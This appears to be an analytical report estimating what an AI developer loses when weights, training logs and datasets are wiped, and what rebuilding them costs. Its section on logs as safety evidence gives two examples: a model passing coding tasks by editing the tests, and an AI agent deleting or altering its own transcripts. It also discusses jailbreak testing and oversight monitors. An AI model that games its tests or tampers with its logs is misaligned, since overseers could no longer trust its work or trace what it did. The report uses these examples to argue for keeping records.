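The chips are also in different places and of different kinds. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and uses several generations of Nvidia chips. Anthropic uses Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A synchronous run works best on one kind of chip with fast connections between them, and engineers have to adapt the training software before moving a run to another kind. Google has trained a model across several data centres,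 but a developer without the software to do that would have to build it during a crisis.

A single large site may be enough to retrain a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's campus in Indiana, built largely for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If Anthropic could devote the whole campus to one run, a run the size of Grok 4's would take about six weeks at 30% utilization. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's data center in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month, or 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One run the size of Grok 4's would therefore occupy that site for about a month, assuming it could use all the chips as efficiently as many small runs do.

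Renting replacement chips at short notice would be expensive. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. That is at most $5.70 an hour per H100-equivalent, because the calculation leaves out the Colossus 2 chips. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may still be paying a large premium. At $5.70 an hour, 468 million hours would cost $2.7 billion. The deal also means xAI could not quickly get Colossus 1 back if it had to retrain a model of its own.

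### Why a second run costs less

Before the first run, the developer had to train many smaller models to choose the architecture, data mixture and training settings. These experiments usually cost far more than the final run. If a record of those choices survives, the developer can skip nearly all of the experiments. Retraining will also bring fewer surprises, because the engineers have already seen the problems that appear only at full scale.

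Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pretraining, thought five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*. He pointed to GPT-4o, a model of GPT-4's quality that OpenAI had trained with methods from the GPT-4.5 programme and "a much smaller number of people". His colleague Daniel Selsam added that knowing somebody else has done a thing makes it much easier. Both remarks are about staff, and they concern a model that was far behind the frontier by then. They also assume that the methods survive. A company that had lost its code and records along with the weights would need more people.

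Repeating GPT-4's training run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would now take 20 million H100-hours, or about $49 million of chip time. On 100,000 H100s it would take eight days, compared with 90 to 100 days for the original run.

Better algorithms lower the bill further, though estimates of how quickly they improve vary. EA Crux Project's wiki *Compute & Hardware* collects several. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. A 2025 estimate using a newer method is a factor of 6. After one year, the 468 million H100-hours would fall to 173 million ($430 million) at the slower rate and 78 million ($195 million) at the faster one. These figures are second-hand, and they apply to reaching the same scores, which is easier than recreating the same model. The saving is also smaller for newer models,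 since one that finished training last month already contains nearly all the improvements its developer knows about.

The biggest single saving applied to models older than the reasoning techniques of late 2024, which use reinforcement learning to train a model to work through problems in steps. In its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI estimated that these techniques could cut the pretraining compute needed for the same performance by roughly ten times, though the factor varies by benchmark. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training matches an older model with $200 million and $2 million. A developer replacing a model from 2026 would not get this saving, since the original would have used the same techniques.

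Nvidia's newer GB200 chip counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, so 100,000 of them would finish the Grok 4 run in 77 days, compared with 195 days on the same number of H100s. They would also use about 43% less electricity for the same work, by Epoch AI's power figures. Renting them would save proportionally less money than time, because newer chips cost more per hour. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 took 310 GWh, which costs $25 million to $62 million at its assumed electricity prices. A company that owned its chips outright would spend roughly that much extra cash to repeat the run on them.

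Sometimes the company would do better to train a different model than to retrain the one it lost. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-5, which very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, did better on many tasks. If OpenAI had lost GPT-4.5 after learning this, it probably would not have paid $390 million to retrain it. The loss from a wipe is at most the cost of the cheapest model that could do the same job, plus the cost of the delay.

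### Starting from what survived

In the best case, a copy of the finished weights survives on the serving machines, and the developer can resume training from it but has to restart the optimizer from zero. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps running averages over roughly the last thousand steps. At 20 seconds a step, rebuilding them takes under six hours, which costs $1.4 million on 100,000 H100s even if the model doesn't improve in that time. It normally would improve, provided the engineers keep the adjustments to the weights small at first.

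A larger problem with served weights is that they have already been through post-training. A developer that wants to change the model's style or try a different kind of reinforcement learning would prefer to start from the pretrained weights. It can train the served weights further, but it can't reliably undo the effects of the earlier post-training.

An older checkpoint saves compute in proportion to how much of the run was complete when it was saved. If the newest surviving checkpoint dates from four-fifths of the way through the Grok 4 run, the remaining fifth takes 94 million H100-hours, which costs $234 million and takes 39 days on 100,000 chips. Engineers can also start from the company's previous model, but its weights fit only a network of the same shape. They can add parameters to an old network, though this requires research and would not restore the lost model.

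Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of another. It is useful when the company can query the surviving model but can't get its files, for example if the only remaining copy is on a partner's machines and the contract doesn't require the partner to hand it over. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that the Chinese developer MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. At an assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange, that is 26 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of a 15-trillion-token pretraining corpus. A model can learn how to behave and solve problems from that many exchanges, but it still needs to be pretrained on other data. A developer distilling its own model could generate far more exchanges, and could also use the probabilities the model assigns to each word, which carry more information than the text alone.

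The developer could take its pretrained weights from another company's open-weight model. Epoch AI put these models about four months behind the frontier in May 2026. Starting from one would spare the developer nearly all of the pretraining, and it would have a usable model as soon as its own post-training finished. It would also inherit the other company's choices of data and architecture, along with any flaws or hidden behaviour. The developer's preference data and reinforcement-learning environments would still work, since they do not depend on particular weights. For a frontier company, this is probably a stopgap to keep customers while the full run proceeds.

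### Why the same weights do not come back

A team could repeat a run with the same code and data and still get a different model. The starting weights are random, and so, normally, is the order of the training data. Both come from a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices, so a team that kept the seed can repeat them. The results can still differ because chips round after every addition, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 comes out as 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) comes out as 1. A different chip, or a different number of chips, adds the parts in another order. The differences are tiny, but they grow over a long run because each step starts from the result of the last one.

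Eliminating the differences between training runs is possible but slow. *OPEN-1B* (2026) trained a small open model so that every operation gives identical bits on ordinary processors and on Nvidia and Apple chips. It used a custom mathematical library and a data loader that keeps the same order on a cluster of any size. It also published checkpoints every 100 steps, so that anyone can rerun a step and compare the result. The model's main matrix multiplications ran several times slower than they would with standard software.

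Getting identical results costs less on a single type of chip. *DASH* (2026) describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry because it helps engineers find out why a run went wrong. It reports that the deterministic mode of widely used software for attention, a central part of these models, can cut throughput by up to 37.9%. Its own method makes the affected part up to 1.28 times as fast. If a whole run slowed by 37.9%, the Grok 4 example would need 754 million H100-hours instead of 468 million, costing about $700 million more. A developer would have little reason to pay that just to be able to recreate lost weights, since a saved copy of a trillion-parameter model takes up only one or two terabytes.

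Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model generates its own training material. If one attempt at a task comes out differently, the next update changes, and so does every later attempt. A model also tends to give varying answers to the same prompt, even with its random choices switched off. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab traced most of this variation to the number of requests a chip handles at once. The company's fix produced identical answers in 1,000 repeated runs of an 8-billion-parameter model but reduced throughput by about 61.5%. Engineers on the SGLang project later lowered that loss to about 34% and extended the approach to fully reproducible reinforcement learning. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that answers also change with the number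 of chips a model is split across. A company that repeated a run on whatever chips it could find would therefore get different attempts.

Differences between repeated runs are better documented for small models than for large ones, because repeating a large run is expensive. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, ten seeds for each of five model sizes up to 410 million parameters. Training followed very similar paths across the seeds, but a few runs were clear outliers, and a team that repeated a run only once could not rule out getting one. Fixing part of the randomness reduces the variation only a little. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final error of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed,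 and 0.0072 when only the data order changed.

Some evidence suggests that larger models trained from different random seeds end up more alike than smaller ones. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much such models disagree about the next token. The models grew more alike early in training and then diverged, and only the larger ones slowly converged again. They agreed more on common words and grammatical words such as "the" than on rare words and words that carry content. If this holds for frontier models, a retrained model would write much like the original but might differ in less common knowledge.

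Benchmark scores can differ even when the models look alike overall. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the benchmark accuracy of models with 1.3 billion parameters varied widely across eight seeds, and still varied substantially when the data order was fixed. Two measures, including the common benchmark HellaSwag, were relatively stable. A developer that checked its retrained model only on stable measures could easily miss a real change.

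### What has to be tested again

Safety test results apply only to the weights that were tested, so they do not carry over to a retrained model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that pretraining a model again from the same seed, on different hardware and software, produced one whose weaknesses to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) matched the original's little better than a new-seed model's did. A developer would therefore have to repeat its tests for jailbreaks, for dangerous capabilities such as help with cyberattacks, and for when the model refuses a request. Customers who had approved the old model for their own use would have to repeat their tests too. The old prompts and test cases can be reused if those files survive, which saves much of the preparation.

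Repeating each test once may not be enough. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model several times with the same recipe and different seeds, and compared the scores on a benchmark of 1,000 questions. The usual error bar for a test of that size is ±3.4 percentage points, which covers only the choice of questions. The variation between training runs was about twice as large. If a retrained model scores five points lower, the drop may therefore be due to chance and not to a worse recipe, but customers would still get the lower-scoring model. The developer could repeat post-training with a few seeds and release the best result, which is much cheaper than repeating pretraining.

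Some tools work only with the old weights and would have to be rebuilt. Monitors that read a model's internal activity depend on where the old model represented each concept, and a new run places them differently. The small add-on files that store a customer's fine-tuning also fit only the original weights, so the company would have to repeat that training, using data that may belong to the customer. Filters that read only the model's input and output text can stay in place, but their thresholds need checking, since the new model may phrase things differently.

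## What is lost with training logs and experiment records

Retraining a lost model costs far less than developing it did, as long as the developer still knows what its earlier experiments found. Some of that knowledge is in the code and in people's heads, and the rest is in the records of past runs, most of which never produced a model that anyone used.

### What the records hold

During training, the software records measurements at every step. Staff watch the loss most closely, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. A plot of the loss over time is called the loss curve. The software also records the size of the adjustments to the weights, the speed of the chips and hardware errors. A settings file lists the choices behind the run, such as the shape of the network, the data mixture, the code version and the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment is.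 A loss curve is nearly useless without these settings, because nobody can tell what produced it.

Many runs are small tests whose purpose is to predict a large one. No team can afford to try several versions of a frontier run, so it trains a series of smaller models and extrapolates, often with a power law:

L(C) = a + b × C^(−k)

L is the final loss, C is the compute, and a, b and k are constants the team fits to its results. Fitting three constants takes at least three test runs, for example at a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the planned compute. Together these use 11.1% as much compute as the final run. For a run like Grok 4's, at $1.2 billion, the tests would cost $130 million, including $117 million for the largest. A team that lost its results but remembered the largest test's exact final loss could repeat the two smaller tests for $13 million and fit the curve again.

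The records also include evaluation results (scores on benchmarks and safety tests) and transcripts (the full text of what a model was asked and what it did). Transcripts take up nearly all the space. On the assumptions used earlier, 10,000 small experiments of 100,000 steps each would produce 16 TB of measurements, little more than one checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model. OpenAI stores tens of petabytes at Snowflake, most of it transcripts, and that data might survive a wipe.

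### What one logbook teaches

Frontier developers keep their records private, so the best public examples are older. In 2022 Meta released the logbook and code for OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3, along with the paper *OPT* (2022). The training run used 992 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the generation before the H100, over about two months. According to *OPT*, staff restarted the job by hand at least 35 times, and the software restarted it an estimated 70 times or more. Glenn Lockwood's notes on the logbook, *OPT-175B*, say the job was running between 51.7% and 58.9% of the time. Another reader's notes, *Lessons from OPT logbook*, give 34 to 35 days of training, which is 57–58% of sixty days.

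Some of the trouble during training was divergence, in which the loss shoots up and doesn't come back down. By comparing measurements across these episodes, Meta's team found that divergence tended to coincide with a spike in the size of the numbers in the network's last layer and a collapse of the loss scalar. The software multiplies the loss by this factor so that very small numbers don't round to zero in a 16-bit format. The team used this pattern to choose which checkpoint to go back to, and then continued with a lower learning rate. It also tried a simpler optimizer, saw progress stall and changed back. The final code wouldn't show that attempt, so a team without the logbook might well try it again.

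Knowledge of this kind becomes outdated. OPT's weights used a 16-bit format with five exponent bits, which limit how large or small a number can be. Most later runs use a format with eight exponent bits, as 32-bit numbers do, and seldom need a loss scalar. By the formula for chip-hours, the roughly 4 × 10²³ operations used to train OPT-175B would now take about 375,000 H100-hours and cost $0.9 million. But repeating the run would not reproduce the logbook, because different chips would fail at different times and the loss might never diverge.

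*ML Engineering* (2024), an online handbook, lists the logbooks of OPT, BLOOM, GLM-130B and IDEFICS, and recommends such records for dealing with instabilities and choosing settings. A frontier developer that had lost its own records could read all four, but OPT's run used about 1% as many chips as a 100,000-chip cluster. A talk on OPT-175B at @Scale, an engineering conference, covered the limits of applying results from small experiments to larger runs and instabilities that appear midway through training. Records from the largest runs are the hardest to replace because small experiments don't reveal the same problems.

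### How much computing went into the experiments

Denain and Wu compared the research compute of three developers with the cost of the final runs behind their published models. Two of the three, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Developer | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final runs | Everything else |
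|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

Because a company spends money on a model months before releasing it, Denain and Wu matched each period's spending with the models released one quarter later. They priced the final runs with the formula given earlier, and randomly sampled the uncertain inputs 50,000 times to see how much the result varied.

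The total for OpenAI is less certain than those for the Chinese companies. Epoch AI based it on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included a projection for the last quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread in the accounts over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes actual research spending $2 billion and the total $5 billion. With a three-year schedule, the total would be $6 billion and final runs' share of it 8%. If OpenAI had not spread the cost, the share would be 12%.

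The cost of the final runs is even more uncertain. GPT-4.5 accounts for about $390 million of OpenAI's $480 million at the midpoints. If it cost $130 million, the low end of its range, final runs would take 4% of OpenAI's research compute, and if it cost $1.2 billion, the high end, they would take 26%. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%, but this is an underestimate because the total still includes spending on video research. There is good evidence that final runs take a minority of research compute, but much weaker evidence that they take a tenth. Meta AI's older paper *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* similarly states that experimentation can in some cases take ten times the resources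 of training the final model.

Denain and Wu hoped that stock-market filings from larger developers would provide better data. Anthropic filed its public prospectus on 26 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from the prospectus that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and its own use of Claude. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split, so outsiders can't separate final runs from experiments. Spending is also growing fast, and You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts it at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone.

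The other large developers have disclosed even less. OpenAI had filed only confidentially when Anthropic's prospectus came out. SpaceX, which owns xAI, filed in May. The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* (2026) reports a 2025 loss of $6.36 billion for its AI division as a whole. Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 is still the only one for a company at the frontier.

### How much the developer would have to repeat

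If final runs take 10% of research compute, a developer that loses its records would lose at most the other 90%, and the real loss would be much smaller. Some of the money went on synthetic data, which the company stores as datasets, and on models it trained but never released. Some paid for idle chips between runs, failed jobs and debugging. Denain and Wu point out that research probably uses chips less efficiently than final runs do, so its share of the operations performed is lower than its share of the spending.

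Many conclusions also exist outside the records. A change that worked goes into the code and becomes the default for the next run. Staff write reports on the main comparisons and remember the results that surprised them. Losing the code and reports along with the logs would be much worse, because staff would have only their memories, and people are more likely to remember that an idea worked than how much it helped.

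Rivals' spending is a partial test of how cheaply a company can regain known results. A company behind the frontier can copy what worked elsewhere, so it should need fewer experiments for each final run. For every dollar spent on final runs, OpenAI spent $9.40 on other research compute, Z.ai $7.10 and MiniMax $3.40. Without its video models, MiniMax's figure would be up to $7.20. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites Z.ai and MiniMax to argue that copying isn't enough to remove the cost of experiments. These ratios probably exaggerate the cost of recovering from a wipe, though, because followers also test new ideas, and a developer that still had its staff would know far more about its old experiments than any follower could.

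A developer that lost its logs and experiment records would have to redo most of the measurements it uses to choose settings for its next, larger model. Its code holds the values that suited the last model, but the best learning rate or data mixture can change with size, and the team needs results from several sizes to see the trend. It would have to rerun at least one series of tests like the one described above.

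The developer would also lose its record of negative results. A successful idea stays in the code, but the team usually removes a failed one, leaving no trace of it there. Old branches in the version history may preserve the attempt, but seldom the reason for dropping it. New staff are the most likely to try it again. Repeating it can be worthwhile, since an idea that failed on a small model sometimes works on a larger one, but a team with good records can choose which failures to retry.

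A rough estimate for OpenAI in 2024 rests on two guesses. The first is that half of the $4.5 billion spent outside final runs went to ideas that failed, and that staff without records would retry some fraction of those ideas. The second is that they would rerun one or more series of prediction tests, each costing $53 million, or 11.1% of the $480 million spent on final runs.

| Case | Series of tests rerun | Failed ideas retried | Cost | Share of the $4.5 billion |
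|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 1 in 20 | $170 million | 4% |
| Middle | 3 | 1 in 10 | $390 million | 9% |
| High | 10 | 1 in 4 | $1.1 billion | 24% |

The low case fits a company that kept its code, reports and staff and lost only the database of measurements. The high case is closer to a company that also lost its reports. If Anthropic's final runs took a tenth of the $5.93 billion, the middle share would come to about $450 million for six months of its records. It could be less, because the $5.93 billion includes Anthropic's own use of Claude. Records from earlier years would add to the loss, but older records would add less because newer methods replace the ones they describe.

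In the middle case the developer repeats about 154 million H100-hours of work. OpenAI had about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI, and the work would have taken 67 days on a quarter of them. On a quarter of its chips a year later, it would have taken 15 days. The real delay would be longer, because researchers choose each round of experiments after seeing the results of the last one.

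### Logs as safety evidence

More computing can't replace the records that matter most for safety, because a repeated training run would produce different attempts at each task. Suppose testers find that a finished model passes programming tasks by editing the tests instead of fixing the program. If the reinforcement-learning samples survive, investigators can search for the first time it did this, find the environment whose grader rewarded the trick, and look for the same flaw in other environments. If only the checkpoints survive, they can test each one to learn roughly when the habit appeared, but they can't see which rewards encouraged it. If only the final weights survive, they can confirm the habit and train against it, but they won't know whether the faulty grader is still being used to train the next model.

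Records of how a deployed model was used matter in the same way after an incident. In early 2026, Anthropic reported on MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude. It needed stored records of who had sent what to count those exchanges and to find that two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, had made fewer. Without them, the company might have noticed unusual traffic in its billing data but could not have worked out which of Claude's skills the requests targeted.

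Evidence from outside the logs is much weaker. In another case from Denain and Wu's article, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, found that Z.ai's model GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. Z.ai might have trained it on Claude's answers, but the model could also have learned the name from AI-written text on the web, and Denain and Wu put little weight on the finding. Logs of requests from Z.ai's accounts, if Anthropic had any, would be far better evidence.

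An intruder with no interest in the company's other files still has a reason to delete logs, because they may be the only record of what the intruder did. Similarly, if an AI agent working under a staff member's account can delete or edit its own transcripts, investigators can't rely on them to find out what it did. Altered logs may be worse than missing ones, because investigators may stop looking if the record seems complete.

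## Rebuilding the pretraining datasets

Many of the experiments in a developer's records test which pages to keep and how much of each kind to train on. If a wipe also destroys the datasets, repeating the processing costs little compared with training a model. Collecting the raw data again can be easy, expensive or impossible, depending on its source.

### From a web page to a training file

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages and follows their links. In *Crawling a billion web pages in just over 24 hours, in 2025*, Chan (2025) fetched 1.005 billion pages in 25.5 hours on twelve rented machines, for $462. The crawler ignored scripts, cut pages off at 250 KB and visited only about a million popular domains. To avoid overloading any site, it waited 70 seconds between requests to the same domain, which allows about 1,200 pages a day from each domain. At that pace, a site with a million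 pages takes more than two years to crawl, however many machines the company rents. If the raw crawl is wiped, a new crawl can fetch only the current version of each page, not the version saved on the original visit.

The next step is to extract the text and discard menus, adverts and layout code. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, built a 15-trillion-token dataset from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages dating back to 2007. Common Crawl also supplies extracted text, but the team found too many menus in it and extracted the text again from the HTML. Small models trained on the new text did better. Reflection, which develops the open-weight model Beam, wrote its own extraction software because the open tools often corrupt or drop mathematics and code, according to the *Beam Model Technical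 Report* (2026). A developer that loses the extracted text but keeps the raw pages needs only processor time and the software to extract it again. If it keeps only the text, it has lost any formulas that an earlier tool dropped.

PDFs take more work, because a model that reads images has to transcribe most of them page by page. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, crawled 238 million PDFs for its open model *Olmo 3* (2025) and kept 108 million after transcription and filtering.

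The next step is to remove duplicates. FineWeb used MinHash, which gives each document a short signature based on its overlapping five-word sequences. Two documents count as duplicates if parts of their signatures match. With FineWeb's settings, the method catches a pair that is 75% similar 77% of the time and a pair that is 85% similar almost always. FineWeb then keeps one random document from each group, so a rerun can keep different ones.

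Quality filtering starts with simple rules. FineWeb drops a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation. For a stricter version, FineWeb's team had Meta's Llama 3 70B score 460,000 pages for educational value and trained a small classifier to imitate the scores. Running the classifier over all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 H100-hours, or $15,000 at $2.50 an hour, and left 1.3 trillion tokens. Reflection cut Beam's English web text from 111 trillion tokens to 52.7 trillion by removing near-duplicates, then to 19.5 trillion with rules and 9.7 trillion with classifiers.

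Finally, engineers decide how much to use from each source, convert the text to tokens and put it in order. Reflection writes the data for the whole run to one fixed file in advance, in training order, and records which document each piece came from. If this file is lost, it can be rebuilt from the filtered text, the proportions and the random seeds. Reflection can also replace the part of the file that a run has not reached yet, so a team could finish an interrupted run on rebuilt data if it knew where the run had stopped. Training on some documents twice by mistake would probably do little harm, since Beam was trained on its data 1.73 times on average anyway.

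*Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family* (2024) gives the processor time for about 60 Common Crawl snapshots. Each snapshot comes from one round of crawling and averages 2.7 billion documents. Conversion took 6,912 CPU-hours, filtering 45,810 and removing duplicates 221,230. The total is about 4,600 CPU-hours per snapshot. For the Arabic model Noor, processing 21 snapshots and some other data used 768 processor cores for 381 hours, or about 13,900 core-hours per snapshot, according to *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor*. At the price Chan paid, a little over nine cents per core-hour, the whole OpenGPT-X job would cost about $26,000.

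### What the company can get again

Public archives are the safest source because other organizations hold them. *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a European multilingual dataset, started from 7.2 PB of archived web pages, including 3.3 PB that the Internet Archive crawled between 2012 and 2020. An earlier version, described in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), reduced 4.5 PB of crawls to 62 TB of text. Teams also return to the archives for material they had discarded. *FineWeb2* (2025) began by re-extracting, from almost 100 snapshots, the 60% of documents that FineWeb had rejected for not being in English.

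Open datasets would also save the company the processing. Besides FineWeb, it could download *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which has 24 trillion tokens, with every document labelled by topic, format and quality. The paper builds specialist subsets using only simple queries on those labels. In its tests, the mathematics subset did 8% worse than the best existing one, while the science and engineering subset did 24.5% better. A developer with nothing left could begin training on such data within days, though probably not on a mixture as good as the one it had lost.

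A seller can usually send licensed data again, unless the contract has ended or the seller has changed or deleted its copy. The company should check which contracts include a second delivery, since it may have to pay again under the others. Some licences also give access to the live site. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) lists the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* among the publications that admit OpenAI's crawlers and block others. OpenAI could collect those articles again, but a rival that collected them before it was blocked could not.

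Rebuilding synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote, depends on that model still being available. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a fully synthetic training set that took 6,145 H100-hours, or $15,000, to produce. Smaller models wrote the set after learning the task from examples written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If Google withdrew Gemini 2.5 Pro, the team would need either those smaller models or the examples to remake the set. Examples from a different model would lead to different text.

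A frontier developer often uses its own unreleased models to write synthetic pretraining text, and the same wipe may destroy them. It would then have to retrain those models before it could regenerate the text. Generating the text can also take a lot of computing. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), generation took 27% of all the computing for a 400-million-parameter model and 19% for one with 1.1 billion parameters. The share falls as the trained model grows because the model that writes the text stays small.

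### What is gone for good

Some pages that the company crawled no longer exist. If Common Crawl or the Internet Archive saved them, the company can get the text there. Otherwise, its own crawl may have held the only copy. This is more likely if the company ran its own crawler for years and reached sites that the public archives missed.

Other pages still exist, but their owners no longer allow AI crawlers. Most state this in robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may read which parts of a site. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for charging AI systems for access, cites the best-known measurement of these restrictions. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of tokens restricted by robots.txt rose from almost none to more than 5% in a group of web corpora, and to more than a quarter in the most actively maintained domains. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4, a widely used dataset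 from 2019.

News sites have closed to AI crawlers faster. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that by May 2025, 60.0% of 3,369 reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of 710 misinformation sites. Any one developer's crawler is barred by fewer than 60% of the reputable sites, but a developer that rebuilt its news collection from a new crawl and obeyed robots.txt would still get a worse selection than the one it lost. A crawler can ignore robots.txt, but that would expose the company to complaints and lawsuits at a bad time. Chan obeyed it and was surprised by how much of the web remained open.

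A new crawl would also contain far more AI-written text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, 2026) ran AI-text detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots and corrected for the detectors' known errors. The share of pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026, and since early 2025 it has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year. It was 11.6% on the domains that other sites link to most and 27.5% on the least-linked ones. The company could filter out the pages that a detector flags, but this would remove some human writing and miss some AI text. Archived snapshots from before 2022 would be a better source of older material. AI-written text isn't necessarily bad for training, and developers produce some on purpose, but the company can't choose which model wrote the text in a new crawl.

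Scanned books are a different case, because the company itself may have destroyed the originals. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* describes how Anthropic bought printed books, removed the bindings and scanned the pages. According to *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, the copyright case that led to the order, Anthropic spent "many millions of dollars" on millions of books, often used copies, and its contractors threw away the paper. The court ruled that this scanning was fair use. An important consideration, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *From Books to Bots*, was that each digital copy replaced a printed one.

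If a wipe destroyed such a library, the company would have neither the files nor the paper copies. Other copies of most titles exist, but the company would have to buy, ship and scan them again. If it needed two million books at $10 each, including scanning, it would spend $20 million. At 100,000 tokens a book, the library would contain 200 billion tokens, or 1.3% of a 15-trillion-token dataset.

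### Worse, or only different

A rebuilt dataset will never match the old one page for page. Whether a model trained on it is worse depends on what changed. The evidence on this comes from developers who compared versions of their own data.

The FineWeb team first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots together, which left 4 trillion tokens. Small models trained on a sample of that text did little better than models trained with no duplicates removed, and far worse than models trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier open dataset. When the team removed duplicates within each snapshot separately, 20 trillion tokens remained and the models matched RefinedWeb. Pages that appear in many crawls tend to be good, and the first method had kept only their newest copies. In a 2013 snapshot, the 10% of the data that survived this method was worse than the 90% it removed, with more adverts and lists of keywords.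 A team rebuilding from the same archive with the same software could therefore get clearly worse data if it set the software to remove duplicates across all snapshots together.

Reflection tested its quality classifier by sorting the same English web text with different classifiers and training a series of models on each result. Models trained on text sorted by a widely used open classifier needed 35% more compute to reach the same loss on general web text as models trained on text sorted by Reflection's own. For a pretraining run the size of Grok 4's, an extra 35% would cost about $400 million. That overstates the damage to a whole model, since English web text made up only 35% of Beam's training tokens and the gain did not extend to code or science. But rebuilding with standard published rules would also harm the code and science data. Reflection found that the usual filters would have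 removed 80–88% of its mathematics, code and science pages, about 1.8 trillion tokens.

Which pages happen to be in the set matters much less. Reflection treats any difference in compute efficiency of less than 5% as noise from random seeds and sampling. For the same reason, FineWeb trained two models on different random samples of each version and averaged their scores. If the company still has its recipe and its main sources, the rebuilt data's compute efficiency should be within 5% of the original's. None of these experiments removed the sites that now bar crawlers, so they don't show how much a model would lose without those sites.

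### Why the recipe can matter more than the data

A company that has its processing code and settings can regenerate lost text from the raw pages. If it loses the code and settings but still has the processed text, it can retrain the same model, but it can't process next year's pages the same way, add a language or correct a mistake in the old filter. If it also has the raw pages, it could train a classifier to distinguish the pages it kept from those it dropped, and use that as a rough substitute for the filter.

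The experiments also went into finding the recipe, and for small models they cost modest sums. FineWeb trained over 70 models to choose its settings, using about 80,000 H100-hours ($200,000), compared with 6,000 to run the classifier once. *It's All Training* used 16,044 H100-hours for its synthetic dataset, 62% of them on development. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025), which presents a family of small reasoning models, used about 15% of its total compute to choose the data and test those choices.

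The tests cost more for a larger model, because the test models have to grow too. Reflection tested changes on models of about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token, before training Beam with 23.4 billion. It gave every size the same number of tokens per parameter, so the computing rises with the square of the size. Assuming six operations per parameter per token and 30% utilization, Beam's full pretraining run would take 3.1 million H100-hours ($7.8 million). One test at 6 billion parameters would take about 206,000 H100-hours ($510,000), so fifteen would cost about as much as the final run. A developer that had also lost its experiment records could combine these tests with the series it has to rerun to choose other settings, so the costs of the two losses partly overlap.

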